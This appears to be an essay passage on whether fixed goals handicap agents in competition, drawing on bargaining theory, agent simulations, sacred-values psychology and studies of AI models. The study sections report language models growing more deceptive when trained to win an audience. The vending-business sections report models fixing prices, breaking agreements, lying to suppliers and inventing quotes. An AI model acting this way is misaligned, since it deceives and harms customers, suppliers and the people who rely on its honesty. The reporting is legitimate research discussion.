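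Schelling described a similar danger in negotiations by letter. If each side signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they may be bound to incompatible positions and lose a deal both wanted. The shipping companies can make the same mistake. If each owner expects the other to keep an ordinary manager, and both appoint managers who act as if a unit cost 22.5 less than it does, each company will earn only 562.5.

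Flexible negotiators have ways out of a deadlock. Schelling noted that one side can sometimes help the other retreat by reinterpreting the other's commitment so that a concession seems consistent with it. Precise wording makes a commitment more believable, but it also makes a bad commitment harder to escape. A company whose charter bans "arms" might settle a dispute with a port by agreeing that signal guns do not count as arms. If the charter forbids every kind of gun and nobody can amend it, the company can't accept this compromise.

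Rivals can exploit an agent whose responses they can predict. If a charter permanently requires a company to pay any ransom for its crew, pirates will know to attack its ships. If the founder wanted to protect sailors, the company might serve that purpose better if it could change the clause and refuse to pay.

Flexible agents can be predictable too. The profit-seeking rival in the shipping example loses almost half its income because everyone knows it will retreat when retreating is more profitable. If its manager had a public, unalterable order to offer 30 units, an aggressive manager on the other side would earn only 773, so that side's owner would have no reason to appoint one. Fershtman and Judd noted that such an order prevents the opponent from manipulating the manager, though it also stops the manager from responding to demand.

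### Bargains that require a new goal

Some bargains require an agent to adopt a new terminal goal. Bostrom and Omohundro both argued that agents normally protect their terminal goals, but they allowed for such cases. Suppose a group of ports will deal only with companies that care about peace in the harbour for its own sake. A hospital company with an income of 100 could raise it to 120 by adding this goal. If it then spent 5 on keeping the peace, it would have 115 left for hospitals. A company that can never change its goals would stay at 100, so it would have 15 less to spend on hospitals, even though hospitals were its original goal.

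The ports would still have to believe that the change will last, and a company that has just rewritten its goals could presumably rewrite them again once it has the cargo. The company therefore does best if it can change its goals once and then visibly lose the power to change them back. The owner who appointed an aggressive manager did much the same. In both cases, a fixed goal helped only after a change that an agent with strictly fixed goals could not have made.

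Two agents might go further and merge their goals. Suppose one company has 60 units of resources and wants to build hospitals, and another has 40 and wants to build lighthouses. Each spends a tenth of its resources guarding against the other, which leaves 54 for hospitals and 36 for lighthouses. If they merged into one company that divided its spending in proportion to what each contributed, it could spend 60 on hospitals and 40 on lighthouses.

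The companies would have to describe the combined goal carefully. Suppose hospitals and lighthouses cost the same, and the new company values each hospital at 0.6 and each lighthouse at 0.4. It will then build only hospitals, because a hospital adds more value for the same money. To get a 60–40 split, the founders could apply those weights to the logarithm of the number of each kind of building, so that each additional one counts for less.

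A strictly fixed goal rules out this merger even though merging would serve both original goals better. The companies might instead sign a contract to divide the spending and each keep its own goal, which would work nearly as well if a court could enforce the contract. Without such a court, the larger company might later seize everything. After a merger, there would be no separate hospital company with a reason to do that.

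### Whether competition favours cooperative values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed mergers of this kind in a December 2025 talk about competition among many AI systems. AI systems might be able to combine their goals directly, since software can share information and internal states far more easily than people can. He thought a growing coalition would have to offer newcomers some share in its values, because an agent that does not care about paperclips has no reason to join a coalition that wants only paperclips. A coalition with a fixed and narrow goal would therefore have more trouble recruiting.

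A merged agent would also have to monitor its own parts. Millidge compared the danger to cancer, in which cells multiply in ways that harm the body they belong to. Merging may therefore save the effort of guarding against a rival but add some of the work of checking successors.

Millidge's main argument was that competition need not eliminate every value except growth. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, just as rigid captains lose their advantage when there are too many of them. Humans also evolved under intense competition and developed affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. He argued that such traits survived because cooperating groups can defeat individuals who fight alone.

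He named several conditions for this. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, memories of how others behaved, and good communication. Cheating must be possible, or they would not need values that discourage it. They must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, and so rely on general rules such as not stealing.

We can test the condition about memory with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents score 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, and an agent that cheats a cooperator scores 5. Once either cheats, both cheat in every later round. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, an agent that keeps cooperating can expect 30 points, while one that cheats immediately can expect 14. An agent that cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate, so memory and reputation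 can explain cooperation without a cooperative terminal goal.

If the chance of another round is only 40%, the selfish agent expects 5 points from cooperating and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake may still cooperate. This helps it in competition only if others can recognise it and choose it as a partner. Cooperative terminal goals are therefore most useful where reputation is too weak to restrain selfish agents but people can still see what their partners want.

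A commenter on the talk raised a related objection to the condition about computing power. Limited computing power explains why agents use simple rules, but not why they would value those rules for their own sake. A child, for example, learns to ask her parents to drive her places and drops the habit when it stops being useful. People use many such shortcuts and abandon them easily. An agent might likewise cooperate out of habit and still turn on its partners when it notices that cooperation no longer benefits it.

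Equal power matters because a strong agent has less need for others' trust. Millidge pointed out that an agent can be stronger than any single rival and still be weaker than all of them together. A coalition can restrain such an agent, but not one that is stronger than all its rivals combined. Another commenter cited how humans have treated other species, which had no way to join forces against them.

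Millidge also worried that single-minded AI systems would have less to trade than people, who want many things at different times. This seems partly right, but a system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers could still trade if one owned iron mines and the other owned furnaces. Both would also gain by avoiding a war. Whether they can benefit from each other depends on their resources and skills as well as their goals.

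Some readers replied that the resulting cooperation might leave humans out. They argued that companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would be worthless to people. In a reply that appears to be Millidge's, the writer accepted much of this, saying that competition can produce good values, as it did in human evolution, but does not do so reliably, and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans.

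Millidge suggested that AI systems might one day read each other's thoughts so well that deception would become impossible, and that many human values might then disappear because nobody would need them. This is plausible if the systems mainly use their access to catch and punish cheating, since that would restrain agents whatever they wanted. But if they also use it to choose partners, models of visible preferences suggest the opposite, because an agent could gain by having a goal that others like. A fixed goal would help here, since partners would have little reason to trust what they had read if the agent could rewrite its goal as soon as the inspection ended.

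## Experiments with artificial agents

An experimenter can let a simulated agent learn new methods while its goal stays fixed, then repeat the trial changing only the goal. Nobody has that much control over a firm or a government, so simulations should give the clearest evidence about whether a fixed goal makes an agent less adaptable. Researchers have run relevant simulations for more than thirty years, at first with simple creatures on a grid and more recently with language models that compete for customers. But most of these experiments did not vary whether an agent could revise its goal.

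### Creatures that inherit their goals

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early experiment with simulated creatures in a world with food and predators. Each creature had two small neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An evaluation network scored the creature's situation, and an action network chose its next move. The creature became more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the score rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. A creature whose evaluation network gave high scores for being near food would therefore learn to approach food.

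The evaluation network never changed during a creature's life, so it acted as an inborn goal, while the action network changed constantly. Children inherited the weights their parents were born with, plus some random mutations, but nothing their parents had learned. The goal was therefore fixed for each individual but could change across generations, so none of these creatures had a fixed goal in the strict sense, which would bind successors too.

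Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that populations with both abilities lasted longest before dying out. They add that populations that could only learn lasted almost as long, while those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

The original paper left out many of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and published their code (*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their creatures lived on a 100-by-100 grid, ate plants and carcasses, and could hide from carnivores in trees. The researchers ran 4,000 trials for each type of creature and recorded when the last one died, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

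| What the creatures could do | Average survival of the population (steps) | Trials still running at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learn only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither, moving at random | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolve only | 837 | 2.3% |

Learning extended survival more than evolution did. Populations that could learn but not evolve lasted 110 steps longer than those with fixed random weights, even though their members did not inherit evaluation networks from successful parents. Adding evolution extended survival by only another 60 steps. Populations that evolved without learning did worse than those that moved at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave evolution too little time. Ackley and Littman had followed one population for millions of steps.

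When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations that could both learn and evolve lasted 1,277 steps on average. Those that could only learn lasted 1,149, longer than any population with neural networks. In this experiment, therefore, how a creature stored its knowledge mattered more than whether it could evolve.

These results support the view that an agent with a fixed goal can adapt well, since every learner in the table kept the same goal for life. They do not show that a fixed goal was better than a changeable one, because no creature had a goal that could change.

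### Goals that stop mattering

Ackley and Littman also examined how the creatures' genes changed during long runs. In early generations, the genes that gave high scores for being near food were much the same throughout the population, while the genes for inborn behaviour varied. Later the pattern reversed. Mitchell and Forrest explain that creatures at first had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if their evaluation network gave high scores for being near it. Once creatures were born approaching food, a mutation that damaged this part of the goal did them little harm.

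The hospital companies whose charters lost the word "hospitals" were in the same position. In the simulation, the damage could have become serious if the food had changed, because creatures with a damaged evaluation network would have struggled to learn what to approach instead. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

An experiment by Hinton and Nowlan shows when it helps to fix a trait at birth. Each simulated network had 20 connections, and only one combination of "on" and "off" settings worked. The network's genes could fix a connection either way or leave it open, and the network then had 1,000 attempts to guess the open ones. If ten connections are correctly fixed and ten are open, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, which gives the network a 62% chance of succeeding within the limit. With 15 correctly fixed and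 the rest open, it needs only about 32 guesses on average. But if even one connection is fixed wrongly, it can never succeed.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution found the perfect network when the networks could learn and never found it when they could not. The networks' connections are methods rather than goals, but a founder who writes a permanent charter similarly saves her successors work at the risk of binding them to a mistake.

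A goal can also be wrong from the start. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could choose whether to mate. When the agents learned from a reward for gaining energy, they became less likely to mate, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers solved this by adding a reward for mating. Learning could then keep a population alive where evolution alone led to extinction.

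The first reward did damage because it rewarded agents for gaining energy, and mating did not help them do that. For the same reason, the agents would have had no reason to rewrite the reward even if they had been able to. The researchers could see the problem because they wanted the population to survive.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the choice of reward as a general mathematical problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its designer has her own measure of success, which they called fitness. She might simply use fitness as the reward, but an agent with limited time and knowledge may achieve more fitness if it learns from something else. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function r* that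 leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from a given reward function, and F(h) is the fitness it achieves. E is the average over all the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events during its life. Since fitness is one of the candidate rewards, the best reward can never do worse than using fitness as the reward.

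The researchers tested the idea in a small world of 36 squares with two boxes in different corners, which varied from one agent's life to the next. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals the agent ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent could gain no fitness until halfway through.

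Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Among those that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry, the best gave the agent 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 at all other times. The best reward function overall also took account of the boxes:

| Situation | Best reward based only on eating | Best reward overall |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.5 | 0.3 |
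| Hungry, a box has just been opened | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, at any other time | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The best overall reward was slightly higher for a hungry agent whenever it opened a box, even an empty one. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, it had already learned the way and could start eating at once. Over its whole life it ate more than an agent rewarded only for eating, which mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Waiting took ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

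Some of the other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat. Wanting a means for its own sake helped only up to a point, as did the inherited liking for food.

In this experiment, the designer's measure of success never changed. The reward stayed the same throughout each agent's life but varied between lives as the researchers searched for a better one. The agent updated its estimate of each action's worth at almost every step. It did well with a reward it could not revise, but only because the researchers had tested thousands of alternatives in the same kind of world. If food had later appeared on the open floor, the same reward would have led the agent to waste time on the boxes.

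Sorg, Singh and Lewis followed in 2010 with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. The designer's goal stays fixed and is the standard for judging each adjustment. Similarly, a shipping company with a fixed charter to raise money for hospitals might revise its captains' bonuses every year to bring in more.

Whether an agent whose reward changes has a fixed goal depends on whether one counts the reward or the designer's measure as its terminal goal. If it is the reward, the agent benefits from revising its terminal goal. If it is the designer's measure, the reward is only a means, and the experiment is another case of flexible methods serving a fixed end. Either way, some standard has to stay fixed while the reward changes. Without one, an agent that could set its own reward might give itself the highest score for doing nothing.

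### Language models trained to win an audience

The designer of a simulated creature on a grid can read its goal from a short list of numbers, but a large language model, an AI system that generates text, has no such list. Any tendency to tell the truth is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so training it to compete may unintentionally weaken that tendency.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this effect in three kinds of competition. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for each task told the model to stay faithful to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with assigned biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between pairs of messages.

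El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the messages that the audience preferred. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what each audience member thought about the messages. They tested the models on new products, candidates and articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive claims and the other messages for numbers that did not appear in the source. El and Zou reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, including some from checks for other problems, and agreed with 88.

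The table shows the results of training with text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of comparisons.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against its untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
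| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False or unsupported claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The share of campaign statements containing populist language rose from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama and from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen.

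Human volunteers who compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama also preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

But the false claims that GPT-4o found cannot explain most of that success. After training, GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of those pitches had beaten their rivals, they would account for 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which Llama exceeded an even score. The rest must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. It may have missed some subtle exaggeration, and El and Zou reviewed only ten of the sales pitches it had passed. On social media, Llama won more often after training while making up fewer numbers, so competition did not always reward making things up.

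The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average relative to the untrained models, and populism by 19%. Invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

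El and Zou's training rewarded winning and did nothing to protect honesty, so the models' restraint was like a company commitment that its directors slowly forget. The experiment shows that an instruction to be truthful may not be enough to keep a model's conduct from changing when it is trained to win. This is evidence that preserving a restraint takes effort, but it does not show how much a model would lose in competition by preserving it.

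El and Zou could measure that loss by training another copy of Llama on the same audience's choices while discarding every message that GPT-4o flagged. If this copy won 55% of its comparisons instead of 55.9%, honesty would have lowered its win rate by 0.9 points. That loss would come from the content of the rules, because the two copies would be under different ones. The small share of flagged sales pitches suggests that the loss in that task might be small.

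### Language models running rival businesses

El and Zou's models wrote single messages and never faced the same rival twice. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tested models over longer periods by having them run a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs its business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average.

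In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in one contest in the summer of 2026. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch's coverage).

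A simple example shows the incentive to undercut an agreed price. Suppose 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. A model that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192. But if its rivals respond with a price war that lowers the price to $1.60, each model will make only $10 a day. The model that undercut the others gains $127 on the first day and then loses $55 a day compared with keeping the agreement, so it is worse off by the fourth day. Undercutting is more profitable only if the agreement was about to collapse anyway, or if the model can get its rivals to cooperate again.

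Opus 5 apparently won back that trust many times. It broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The pseudonyms may have helped, since a bad reputation does little harm to a model whose rivals cannot identify it.

Opus 5 also finished with the most money, though it is unclear how much of this was due to its conduct. Vending Times reports $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance, while the other account reports the same sum as profit. Andon Labs scores models that run a business alone by average balance, so the figure may not come from the shared market.

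In an earlier Arena contest, GPT-5.5 won by making more money than Claude Opus 4.7, and it was also the more honest of the two. It refunded its customers and quoted real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price-fixing.

Honesty and fair competition can conflict. A model that always keeps its promises is an ideal partner in a price-fixing agreement, because its rivals can raise their prices without fear that it will undercut them. If its honesty were permanent and visible, it might earn more at customers' expense. To protect customers, a designer would have to forbid price-fixing as well as lying, and that extra rule might cost the model money.

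A model's restraint may also fail to carry over to its successor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 bargained deceptively, that Opus 4.8 largely did not, and that Claude Fable 5 did so again. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In an Arena contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

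These contests show how particular models behave when they compete, but they provide little evidence of how much restraint hurts performance. The models differ in their skill at planning, pricing and managing stock, as well as in their honesty. The published results don't show whether Opus 5 would have won by more or come last if it had kept its promises. A fairer comparison would give two copies of one model different rules and let them compete in the same market. Even that would mainly measure the effect of what the rules require, rather than the effect of having fixed goals.

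### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments tests the same goal both when an agent can revise it and when it cannot. A modified version of the vending simulation could make this comparison. Suppose three companies use the same language model and start with the same money. The first has no rule about refunds. The second must refund every customer who reports a faulty item, but its owner will repeal the rule if refunds exceed a tenth of sales for a month. The third has the same refund rule, but its software pays refunds automatically and nobody can repeal the rule. Halfway through the year, customers start making false claims.

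The two companies with a refund rule should earn about the same until the false claims begin. After that, the owner of one can drop the rule, while the other company must keep paying refunds. As with the wooden ships and their twin, the difference in earnings between these two companies is the cost of fixity, and the difference between the company without a rule and the one with a repealable rule is the cost of content.

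The experimenters should run the test twice, once with customers who know whether each company can repeal its rule and once with customers who do not. The results might look like this, with invented figures for each company's final balance:

| Company | Customers do not know | Customers know |
|---|---|---|
| No refund rule | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rule that the owner can repeal | $9,500 | $9,600 |
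| Rule that nobody can repeal | $7,000 | $8,400 |

Making the refund rule permanent costs the company $2,500 when customers don't know about the rules, but only $1,200 when they do, because some customers prefer a company that can never refuse them a refund. If enough customers cared, permanence could bring a net gain, as it did for the owner who appointed an aggressive manager.

The test should specify who can repeal the rule and when. If the model has that power but never uses it, like the directors who love wooden ships, the two companies with refund rules will earn the same. The permanent rule must also stay in force throughout the test, and El and Zou's results suggest that a written instruction is not enough to ensure this if the model continues to be trained.

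A refund rule restricts conduct, so the experimenters should also try a goal that does not, such as giving the whole final balance to a hospital. If the argument is right that fixed goals leave strategy free, a company that can never change this goal should do as well as one that can. The experimenters would need to record both the final balance and the amount the hospital receives.

To see what happens when agents have successors, which a one-year contest cannot show, the experimenters could run many seasons and let the richest companies found new ones. Some companies would pass on their goals word for word, while others would let the model rewrite the goals for its successor. If goals that change do better in competition, the companies that rewrite theirs should gradually take over the market.

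Experimenters could run a version of this test with fewer resources in the world that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt. Some lineages would copy their evaluation networks exactly from parent to child, others would allow mutations, and a third group would also let the network change during a creature's life. After many generations, the experimenters would make the familiar plants poisonous, add a new kind of food, and see whether lineages with unchanging goals died out sooner.

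Such a test would need many runs because luck has a large effect. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials, survival times for populations that could learn and evolve typically differed from the average by nearly 500 steps. With 4,000 trials of each type, a difference of about 21 steps between two types would stand out from chance. With five runs of each, the number Andon Labs uses to score a model, the difference would have to be about 600 steps. Results from a vending business may vary less, but an experimenter would have to measure how much they vary before concluding from five runs that a fixed goal made no difference.

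## Experiments on people who refuse to trade certain values

An experimenter can give a simulated company a refund rule that nobody can repeal, but cannot give a person a permanent goal. But many people already have values they say they would never trade for any benefit, and psychologists have studied how they react when someone proposes such a trade. These experiments help show whether rigid values can stop people from even considering an option, including one their values would allow.

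*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. Most people would think badly of parents who worked out a price for their child, even if the parents then decided not to sell. On this view the comparison itself does damage, so a decent person won't make it. The definition concerns how people talk about and treat a value, and their choices may not match, so a sacred value is not quite the same as a fixed goal.

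### An administrator who hesitates

In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Some read that he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. The researchers called this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. Others read that Robert had one liver for two dying boys, a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. The story also varied whether Robert decided quickly or only after long and difficult thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Participants then rated Robert and his decision on seven-point scales.

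| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny and gave up the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the money for other uses | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose between two boys (average) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Hesitating made Robert, the administrator, look better when he had to choose between two boys, but worse when he had to choose between a boy and money. In the second case, hesitating lowered his rating by about 1.9 points if he then saved Johnny and by about 0.6 if he kept the money. Being seen to hesitate therefore does the most harm to an administrator who intends to make the choice others approve of.

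Suppose the new equipment would have saved ten other children. Robert could find this out only by studying what else the money would buy. If he approves the transplant at once to protect his reputation, the ten children die because he didn't check, even though a concern for children's lives would favour saving ten rather than one. Participants weren't told how many lives the equipment might save, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged Robert if they had known.

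Participants who had read about the taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the tragic one (4.9 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely reading about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They accept that the story may instead have persuaded people that hospitals need more help.

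How much a person risks by considering a trade depends on who is judging them. In another of their experiments, members of student political groups judged the buying and selling of things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but libertarians hardly objected. There were only 12 libertarians, but the result makes sense because libertarians generally approve of any deal that both sides want. A manager who answered only to libertarians could therefore consider a market in kidneys without losing their respect.

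### Statistics that people decline to use

Insurers set prices using base rates, or how often something happens in a whole group. Tetlock and colleagues asked 199 students about an insurance executive choosing where to sell home insurance. In three towns, 10% of houses suffered a fire or break-in each year, and in three others fewer than 1% did. Some students also learned that the risky towns were 85% Black. Of these students, those with liberal views on race gave the strongest support for charging every town the same price, 6.6 on a nine-point scale. No other group scored above 5 in any version, including one in which the risky towns were mostly white.

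A second study asked 330 people to act as the insurer. They set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk zone, where the company needed $1,000 per policy to make a fair profit, compared with $200 and $100 in the two safer zones. Some then learned that most people in the high-risk zone were Black, and could revise their price. Of these, 27 of the 52 liberals lowered it, as did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives.

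Participants knew that the company could also make a fair profit by charging everyone $430. But this would work only while people in the safer zones kept buying. A rival that charged by risk could offer them policies for $100 and $200. The first company would be left with customers in the high-risk zone and fall $570 short on each policy. A law requiring every insurer to charge one price would remove this disadvantage.

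The liberal students do not seem to have overlooked any of this. They were no more likely than others to dispute the accuracy of the figures or to claim that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. They said the company should not use the figures even if they were accurate and using them was profitable. They were therefore accepting a side constraint and the lost profit that came with it, and that loss results from the content of their values.

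Such refusals may also be limited to the protected belief. In a further study, Christian fundamentalists strongly rejected suggestions that chance events could have changed the course of Jesus's life, for example that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Fundamentalism made no difference to how people judged similar reasoning about ordinary families and criminal trials. The ordinary questions were easy, so this is weak evidence, but the study did not find that protecting one belief makes people worse at reasoning about other subjects.

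### Offering money for something sacred

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked about compromises that participants would have to live with, rather than imaginary trades that students lose nothing by refusing. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises. Absolutists, who said that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving up the disputed land or right, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

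The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a peace deal. In one set of deals, shown to students, the first version said Palestinians would have their own state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added that Israel would pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third offered no money, but said Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

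Adding money to the deal made non-absolutists less hostile to it, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The same pattern appeared among settlers when the deal included $1 billion a year from the United States to Israel for a century, and again when the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism.

A fixed goal does not by itself explain the added anger. If no sum could make up for losing Jerusalem, an offer of money should leave an absolutist as opposed as before. The anger probably comes from the suggestion that Jerusalem is for sale. An agent could refuse every such trade permanently without getting angrier at the offer.

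The symbolic concession reduced hostility among absolutists. Among students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, so if 30% would otherwise have reacted that strongly, about 18% would after the concession. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters, and among refugees, it halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. The evidence was less consistent on violence than on anger. The reduction in settlers' average support for violence was only borderline statistically significant, and the researchers reported no reduction for students.

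These concessions were meant to have no practical value. For example, the settlers' deal already said Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to give up the right of return would have changed little in practice. Participants who read about a concession also didn't become more confident that the deal would succeed.

A negotiator who has only money to offer may therefore lose deals with such people that an apology or formal recognition would help save. Even so, a Palestinian family that would accept a declaration but not a payment ends up $10,000 poorer than one that would take the money, so its sacred value costs it money even when the deal goes through. The study measured how hostile people were to deals they all initially opposed, so it does not show that many would have accepted.

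Symbolic concessions can also be hard to obtain, since they require the other side to give up something sacred of its own. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas leader who wanted Israel to apologise for the events of 1948 before the two sides discussed the refugees' return. A former Israeli general wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before Israel would deal with it. If each side waits for the other, neither gets the concession that might have made a compromise bearable.

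The psychologist Scott Atran, who co-wrote the study, later described similar results among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). According to Atran, money backfired even with values that did not begin as religious ones, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These results make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one conflict, but they are not an independent check because the same team did the research.

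### How absolute the values are

Some people may call a value absolute without having thought about it much. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested this in seven small studies of "protected values", their name for values that people refuse to trade. In the first, 50 students judged 57% of 13 acts, such as cutting down an old forest or buying clothes made by children, to be unacceptable however great the benefits. When an interviewer asked for exceptions, the students could think of one for about half of these, but they changed their answer in only about a tenth of cases.

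In a later study of 63 people, some groups looked for exceptions to half of the acts on a list. The share of those acts that they called absolutely wrong fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other half stayed almost the same. People had to reconsider each value separately, and they kept many of the values.

Small risks weakened these refusals more. In another study, participants acted as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, reduce child malnutrition but also kill a few people or drive wild plants to extinction. Some said the wheat would be unacceptable if it did any harm. If they had meant this literally, they should have rejected even a tiny risk, because an infinitely bad outcome multiplied by one in ten million is still infinitely bad. But when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved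 the wheat 43% of the time, compared with about 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

Participants might have treated a probability of one in ten million as zero. To check this, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125. People with protected values were also more willing to accept smaller amounts of harm, and the amount affected their answers about as much as it affected those of people without such values. Baron and Leshner concluded that these are "strong opinions, weakly held". If so, people with protected values refuse fewer profitable options than they claim to, and are less reliable partners than an agent that would never give in.

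These studies do not contradict the results from Israel and the Palestinian territories. Giving up East Jerusalem is neither small nor improbable, and an adversary offering money is different from a researcher asking for exceptions. Baron and Leshner also warned that their results do not predict behaviour, since people often break their own rules and regret it.

*The price of your soul* reports an auction in which people could sell some of their earlier choices for real money, up to $100 each, by signing a document. Most sold some and refused to sell others, although signing committed them to nothing. The paper argues that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few of those who named a price asked for nearly $100. But those prices are weak evidence about the people who refused to name one, some of whom might have signed for $100,000.

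Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. In an earlier experiment, people softened their opposition to organ sales if he convinced them that the sales would save lives, that poor patients would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation.

Some of these changes of mind are simply learning. If organ sales really would save lives, a person who accepts them because she values life has found a better method without changing her goal. The hospital administrator would also be right to change his mind if he learned that the equipment would save ten children. But an opponent might get the same agreement with a misleading description, and people who accept redescriptions too easily can lose what they meant to protect. People who reject every redescription,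 however, will miss some good options.

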